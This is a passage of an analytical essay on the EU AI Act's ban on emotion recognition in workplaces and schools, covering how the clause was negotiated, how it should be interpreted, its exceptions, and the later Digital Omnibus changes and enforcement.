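Accounts of who pushed for what come from the press. According to a Euractiv report that Henning summarises, Tudorache supported the Council's demands on prohibitions at least for a time, as did Iratxe García Pérez, the Spanish leader of the Socialists and Democrats. Her party governed Spain, which held the Council's presidency and wanted a deal. Benifei opposed the demands, and Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more prohibitions. It is not known whether they offered to drop police and borders from the ban in exchange for something else, such as tighter limits on facial recognition.

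### A new reason for a narrower ban

The negotiators also rewrote the justification. Recital 44 of the final Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Recital 44*, keeps the "serious concerns about the scientific basis" and the same three shortcomings. It drops the sentence that singled out police, borders, workplaces and schools as places where unreliable systems invite abuse, and instead cites "the imbalance of power" at work and in education. The legislators reasoned that this imbalance, combined with the systems' intrusiveness, could lead to worse treatment of individuals or whole groups.

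The new recital gives a good reason for banning emotion recognition at work and in schools. Unlike the old recital's objections, it would still apply if the technology improved.

Unequal power is a poor reason to limit the ban to workplaces and schools, since it seems to justify a ban in police stations even more. An employee can at least look for another job, while an asylum seeker in an interview has nowhere else to apply from.

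One defence of the distinction is that criminal suspects have lawyers, rules of evidence and a judge, while an employer's decisions usually attract less scrutiny. But workers also have unions and labour courts, and a border guard may send someone for questioning, or refuse entry, long before any judge hears of it. National governments are also sensitive about policing and may want to keep the EU out of it, but that cannot explain the omission either, since Article 5 restricts facial recognition by the police.

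The governments based their case on public security. The Council cited the specific needs of law enforcement authorities in its summary of the deal, reproduced in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Council of the EU summary of AI Act agreement* (2023). EPP members had made the argument more fully in June. Lenaers said that lawmakers should discuss how to protect citizens with AI as well as from it. Sara Skyttedal, a Swedish member, accused the left of obstructing better control of borders and migration. On this view, the aims of police and border authorities are important enough to justify intrusions that an employer's aims would not, and strict duties for high-risk systems are better than a ban.

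The security argument is reasonable for facial recognition, which can find a missing child if it works. It is weaker for emotion recognition, because any security benefit depends on the system giving officers accurate information, and the legislators open recital 44 by questioning whether it can. During the June debate Petar Vitanov, a Bulgarian Socialist, said of biometric surveillance that "when a technology is flawed, it's flawed no matter who uses it". A government could still answer that even a weak signal has some use, or that the technology may improve, but those are arguments for supervised trials. None of the EPP speakers in June named a crime that emotion recognition had helped to solve or prevent.

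A recital explains what the law forbids, and legislators don't have to show that everything they leave alone is harmless, so recital 44 is consistent but incomplete. It explains why the ban covers workplaces and schools. Judging by the trilogue record, the more likely reason the ban leaves out police and borders is that the governments wanted them excluded.

### The group's verdict and the question of credit

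The European Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Greens/EFA voted 58 to 6 in favour, according to the roll call. The Left, which had also campaigned against biometric surveillance, voted 21 to 4 against, with 4 abstentions.

In a statement that day, Greens/EFA (2024) welcomed a "historic step". Lagodinsky credited the group's efforts with banning "emotions surveillance of students and employees". He regretted that the protections against facial recognition were not stronger, but did not mention that police and border authorities could still use emotion recognition. On its campaign page from the weeks before the vote, the group said that some uses were banned "following our pressure" and that it would also have liked to ban police systems that predict who is telling the truth.

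The group had claimed more in June 2023. In Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023), Lagodinsky called the bans on biometric mass surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing "a big win for our group" and said that the Commission had proposed none of them. He was right that the Commission had not proposed a ban on emotion recognition. His claim is too strong for biometric surveillance, because the Commission had already proposed to forbid police from using real-time facial recognition in public, with three exceptions.

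The second half is harder to judge. The group's members were among the first in Parliament to draft a ban, and van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky took part throughout the negotiations. Yet the adopted texts have little in common with the Greens' own draft recital, which was based on dignity and free expression. The scientific reasoning in recital 26c is closer to Kolaja's, and the wider definition is close to Thun und Hohenstein's. With so many amendments proposed, these similarities do not prove who wrote the text.

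Other groups supplied both rapporteurs and most of the votes for the June text. According to the press accounts, it was Benifei, a Social Democrat, who resisted the Council in December. Outside Parliament, the EU's data protection bodies called for a ban in 2021. EDRi's *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) credits eighty organisations and a quarter of a million supporters with the wider result on biometric surveillance. AK Europa, the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, had asked specifically for a ban on emotion recognition at work.

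Greens/EFA can fairly claim to have helped put emotion recognition on Parliament's list of proposed bans. Its claim to the final ban is weaker, because the governments were already considering conceding bans in workplaces and schools during the talks. The group and its allies lost in the areas where the governments resisted.

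## What the law now forbids and allows

The ban in the final Act is a single clause, Article 5(1)(f), which took effect on 2 February 2025. It forbids anyone to place on the market, put into service or use AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The most detailed reading of the clause is in the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which appeared two days later. The guidelines are non-binding and each case needs its own assessment, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Only the Court of Justice can settle what the clause means.

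The ban is less clear when emotion recognition is only a side function. *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, gives the example of a meeting transcription program that can also infer speakers' emotions. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that a supplier may break the ban if its product is merely capable of inferring emotions. Taken literally, that could cover any general-purpose model that can label emotions. The case is simpler against an employer who uploads an applicant's video to such a model and asks whether she was nervous, because he is using AI to infer her emotions.

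### Emotions, expressions and physical states

Article 3(39) of the Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" of people from their biometric data. The ban in Article 5(1)(f) does not use this term, but the Commission still applies the definition so that the ban and the rules for high-risk systems have a similar scope.

As a result, the ban does not cover software that infers emotions from the content of a text. This clause does not stop an employer from scanning staff emails for angry words, but it does forbid inferring anger from the way someone types, because typing rhythm is biometric data. The wording of Article 5(1)(f) would allow a broader reading, since it does not mention biometric data.

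The Act's definition of biometric data omits the GDPR's condition that the data must allow or confirm someone's identification. A wristband that measures only the pulse can therefore fall under the ban, which closes the gap that Thun und Hohenstein tried to close in 2022. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that, under recital 14, the term should be interpreted in the light of the GDPR. If a court read the GDPR's condition into the Act, many systems that cannot identify anyone would fall outside the ban.

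Recital 18 gives happiness, anger, shame and satisfaction as examples of emotions. The definition of emotion recognition does not cover physical states such as pain or fatigue, so an airline may use AI to detect that a pilot is tired. It also does not cover the mere detection of obvious expressions and gestures. In one of the Commission's examples, a broadcaster counts how often its newsreaders smile. This is not emotion recognition, although concluding that a newsreader is happy would be.

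Both limits are easy to exploit. A manager who receives a daily count of each cashier's smiles can infer who is unhappy without the system doing so. Wolters Kluwer warns that developers may describe a product as detecting expressions when it really infers inner states. The distinction between fatigue and emotion is just as weak. Under this clause, a lecture hall camera could lawfully report students as tired but probably not as bored, although both reports might rely on the same drooping eyelids.

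### Whether the ban covers intentions

The definition of emotion recognition in Article 3(39) includes intentions, but the ban in Article 5(1)(f) and recital 44 mention only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban seems to leave intentions out. Its example is software that analyses an employee's face during video calls and predicts that he intends to resign. The Commission and the Dutch data protection authority both read intentions into the ban. Wolters Kluwer agrees because such predictions expose workers to the same risks.

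The wording favours the narrower reading. The legislators had a defined term that included intentions, but they used other words for the prohibition, which carries the Act's highest fines. The Commission's reading is at least consistent, though, because it also takes the limit to biometric data from that definition. It would be odd to apply that limit, which helps employers, while leaving out intentions, whose inclusion helps workers.

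The two readings will often lead to the same result, because many systems infer an intention from an emotion. The guidelines mention software that judges a student to be furious and about to become violent. Inferring the fury is enough to trigger the ban. A harder case would be a lie detector for job applicants that used only pauses and eye movements and never produced a score for nervousness.

### Workplaces and education institutions

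The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, to include warehouses, shops, cars and virtual workspaces. It considers trainees, volunteers and the self-employed protected as well as employees. It also includes job applicants, because the imbalance of power already exists during recruitment. Under this interpretation, the job interview that Kolaja described in 2022 would be illegal if the software infers the applicant's stress.

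A call centre may not track its employees' anger through their voices, but it may track its customers' anger, for example to help staff cope with difficult callers. A manager could therefore monitor employees indirectly, by ranking them by how angry their callers sound, without inferring any employee's emotions.

Supermarkets may use cameras to infer that a customer is about to commit a robbery, if they do not track employees and have sufficient safeguards. In some places, such as a football stadium that screens for aggression, the cameras will inevitably film security staff too. The Commission considers such systems lawful because assessing the staff is not their main purpose, but the operator must ensure that the system does not harm the staff.

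The ban covers public and private education institutions at every level, online or in person, and protects applicants for admission as well as students. Someone learning a language on her own may use an app that infers her emotions, but the ban applies if a school requires its students to use the same app. A university may track students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, but not to infer anxiety.

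The guidelines also allow some training uses. Call centre workers may practise with emotion recognition if the results never reach the people who decide on promotions, and student actors may do so if the results cannot affect their marks. Article 5(1)(f) contains no exception for training, so a company that relies on the guidelines risks a court applying the clause as written.

### The medical and safety exceptions

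The Commission reads both exceptions narrowly. Under its guidelines, therapeutic use means using a CE-marked medical device, one whose manufacturer has declared that it meets EU requirements, including a clinical evaluation. Tools that help autistic employees or students, or improve access for blind or deaf people, also qualify as medical, but software that measures wellbeing, motivation or job satisfaction does not.

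Employers may not use the medical exception to look for burnout or depression, even though depression is an illness. An employer who learns that an employee is depressed could use the information against them. The ban does not cover doctors who use emotion recognition while examining patients.

The safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, so an employer cannot use it to prevent theft or fraud. General stress monitoring is also illegal. An employer may monitor stress or concentration only where a lapse would create a specific danger, for example when someone handles dangerous machinery or chemicals. Even then, monitoring is allowed only if it is strictly necessary and less intrusive methods would not be enough, and the employer may not use the data to judge performance. The Act also lets national governments adopt rules that protect workers better, so they could forbid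 even medical uses at work.

The Act allows emotion recognition in settings where mistakes can injure people, which may seem contradictory given the doubts about its science in recital 44. If software fails to detect a crane operator's panic and his supervisors trust it, he may be in more danger than without it. For medical devices, clinical evaluation partly addresses this objection because the manufacturer must produce evidence about the particular product. Kolaja's text also exempted health uses, and the Greens' recital required clinical validity for therapeutic tools. Both drafts therefore left open the possibility that the technology might have some legitimate uses.

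The safety exception is harder to defend because it comes with no such test. The Commission mentions a written expert opinion only as a possible safeguard, and the Act's accuracy requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. A false alarm may do little harm, such as stopping a machine for a minute, whereas a false reading in a job interview may keep someone from getting the job. That difference helps defend the exception only if the system also detects real danger. Otherwise, an authority could object that the monitoring isn't necessary for safety.

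### One stress detector in five settings

If a company sells a system that infers stress from a person's face and voice, the system's legal status depends mainly on where the customer uses it and on whom.

| Setting | Status under the Act | What the Act requires in December 2026 | What changes on 2 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job interview | Banned | No use | Nothing |
| School exam | Banned | No use | Nothing |
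| Police interview | High-risk | Inform the suspect, unless the exemption for crime applies | High-risk duties begin |
| Border post | High-risk | Inform the traveller, unless the exemption for crime applies | High-risk duties begin |
| Shop, used on customers | High-risk | Inform the customers | High-risk duties begin |

The table treats stress as an emotion. Wolters Kluwer notes that the Act leaves this open, and that the guidelines only imply that it is one, by treating general stress monitoring at work as illegal. If a court classed stress as a physical state like fatigue, the system would no longer count as emotion recognition, so the ban, the high-risk classification for emotion recognition and the duty to inform would not apply to it.

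Emotion recognition systems outside the ban are high-risk because they appear in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. A system is exempt from this status if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. But systems that profile people cannot be exempt, and scoring an individual's stress very likely counts as profiling.

The ban depends on a person's role, so it can protect some people in a room and not others. When police film an interview, they may not use emotion recognition on the officer, who is at work, but the ban does not protect the suspect. In a shop, it protects the cashier but not the customer.

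Some uses of emotion recognition on customers may break the Act's other prohibitions. An advertising screen that detects a passer-by's distress and exploits it could fall under its bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, if it meets all the conditions of those bans.

### Police and border uses until the high-risk duties begin

The duties for the high-risk uses in Annex III were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which entered into force six days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

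Operators of systems already on the market or in service before December 2027 have to comply only if someone later changes the system's design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. A police force could therefore start using a stress detector in 2027 and run it for more than two years without the safeguards that the governments had preferred to a ban. A shop has no final deadline, so it could keep using an unchanged system indefinitely.

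The postponement did not cover the duty to inform people in Article 50(3). According to Morais Leitão's *European Parliament approves Digital Omnibus package on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, 2 August 2026 remained a key date because the transparency duties were largely unchanged. But Article 50(3), unlike the 2021 proposal, exempts emotion recognition that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, subject to safeguards. A suspect may therefore never learn that software assessed his voice, though the authority should tell a traveller at an ordinary border check unless it can show that it uses the system to detect crime.

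Data protection law applies throughout. The European Union restated in the Omnibus that the AI Act does not affect the GDPR or Directive 2016/680, which governs how police and criminal justice authorities handle personal data. Under the directive, police need a legal basis for using the data, and the use must be necessary for their task. The GDPR covers shops and much of border control. Police use of emotion recognition is therefore regulated, but until the high-risk duties begin, nobody has to show under the AI Act that the system is accurate.

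In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had breached the GDPR by using AI to analyse the emotions of employees and customers from their voices, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions. The decision also protected customers, whom Article 5(1)(f) does not cover, so it supports EPIC's view that existing law already restricts emotion recognition. But it doesn't establish a general prohibition, and police are subject to different rules from banks.

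### Attempts to change, interpret and enforce the ban

The Omnibus left Article 5(1)(f) unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

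The European Parliament's *Amendementen 171* (2026), a collection of committee amendments to the bill, contains eleven that concern Article 5, none of which deals with emotion recognition. The one from Greens/EFA, tabled by van Sparrentak and the Czech Pirate Markéta Gregorová, targeted AI that generates sexualised images. Pernando Barrena Arza of The Left tried to widen the older ban on real-time biometric identification by police.

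The Commission wanted to stop requiring companies to register a system when they consider it exempt from high-risk status. Greens/EFA and members of several other groups moved to delete this change, and the final Omnibus does not contain it. A company that considers its emotion recognition system exempt must therefore still register it.

In the European Parliament's *Advies van de Commissie juridische zaken* (2026), Lagodinsky's committee also focused on intimate images and called for an explicit ban on "nudification" apps. It noted that the Commission must assess every year whether the list of prohibited practices needs amending. Supporters of a broader ban on emotion recognition can use that review to raise the matter again.

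The Dutch data protection authority asked the public how to interpret the ban before it took effect. The consultation ran from 31 October to 17 December 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidance on use of AI systems for emotion recognition in the workplace* (2024). The authority itself interpreted the ban broadly, including home offices, distance learning and recruitment. DataGuidance reports that the authority also regarded emotion recognition outside work and education as high-risk.

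In reply to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, Amnesty International (2025) and eight other organisations said the ban should extend beyond work and education. The authority could not extend it, because only the EU's legislators can change the Act's scope. In February 2025 it published a summary of the replies and its next steps (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Responses and next steps call ban emotion recognition in workplace*, 2025). *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban* (Werner, 2025) presents the outcome as a call for clearer rules. The consultation concerned how to interpret the ban, and the authority made no finding against any employer or school.

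Breaking the ban can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The 7% limit applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company that turns over €2 billion could be fined up to €140 million.

National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law, are mainly responsible for enforcement (Pingen, 2025). The Omnibus gave the Commission's AI Office sole responsibility for many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If an employer uses such a system to read applicants' emotions, the AI Office would usually deal with the supplier, and a national authority would deal with the employer.

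It is unclear whether any authority or court had applied Article 5(1)(f) by December 2026. In its analysis of the clause, the Future of Privacy Forum discusses only one enforcement case, the Budapest Bank decision, which predates the Act. The disputes over intentions, stress and training therefore still depend on the wording of the Act and on guidelines that no court has to follow.
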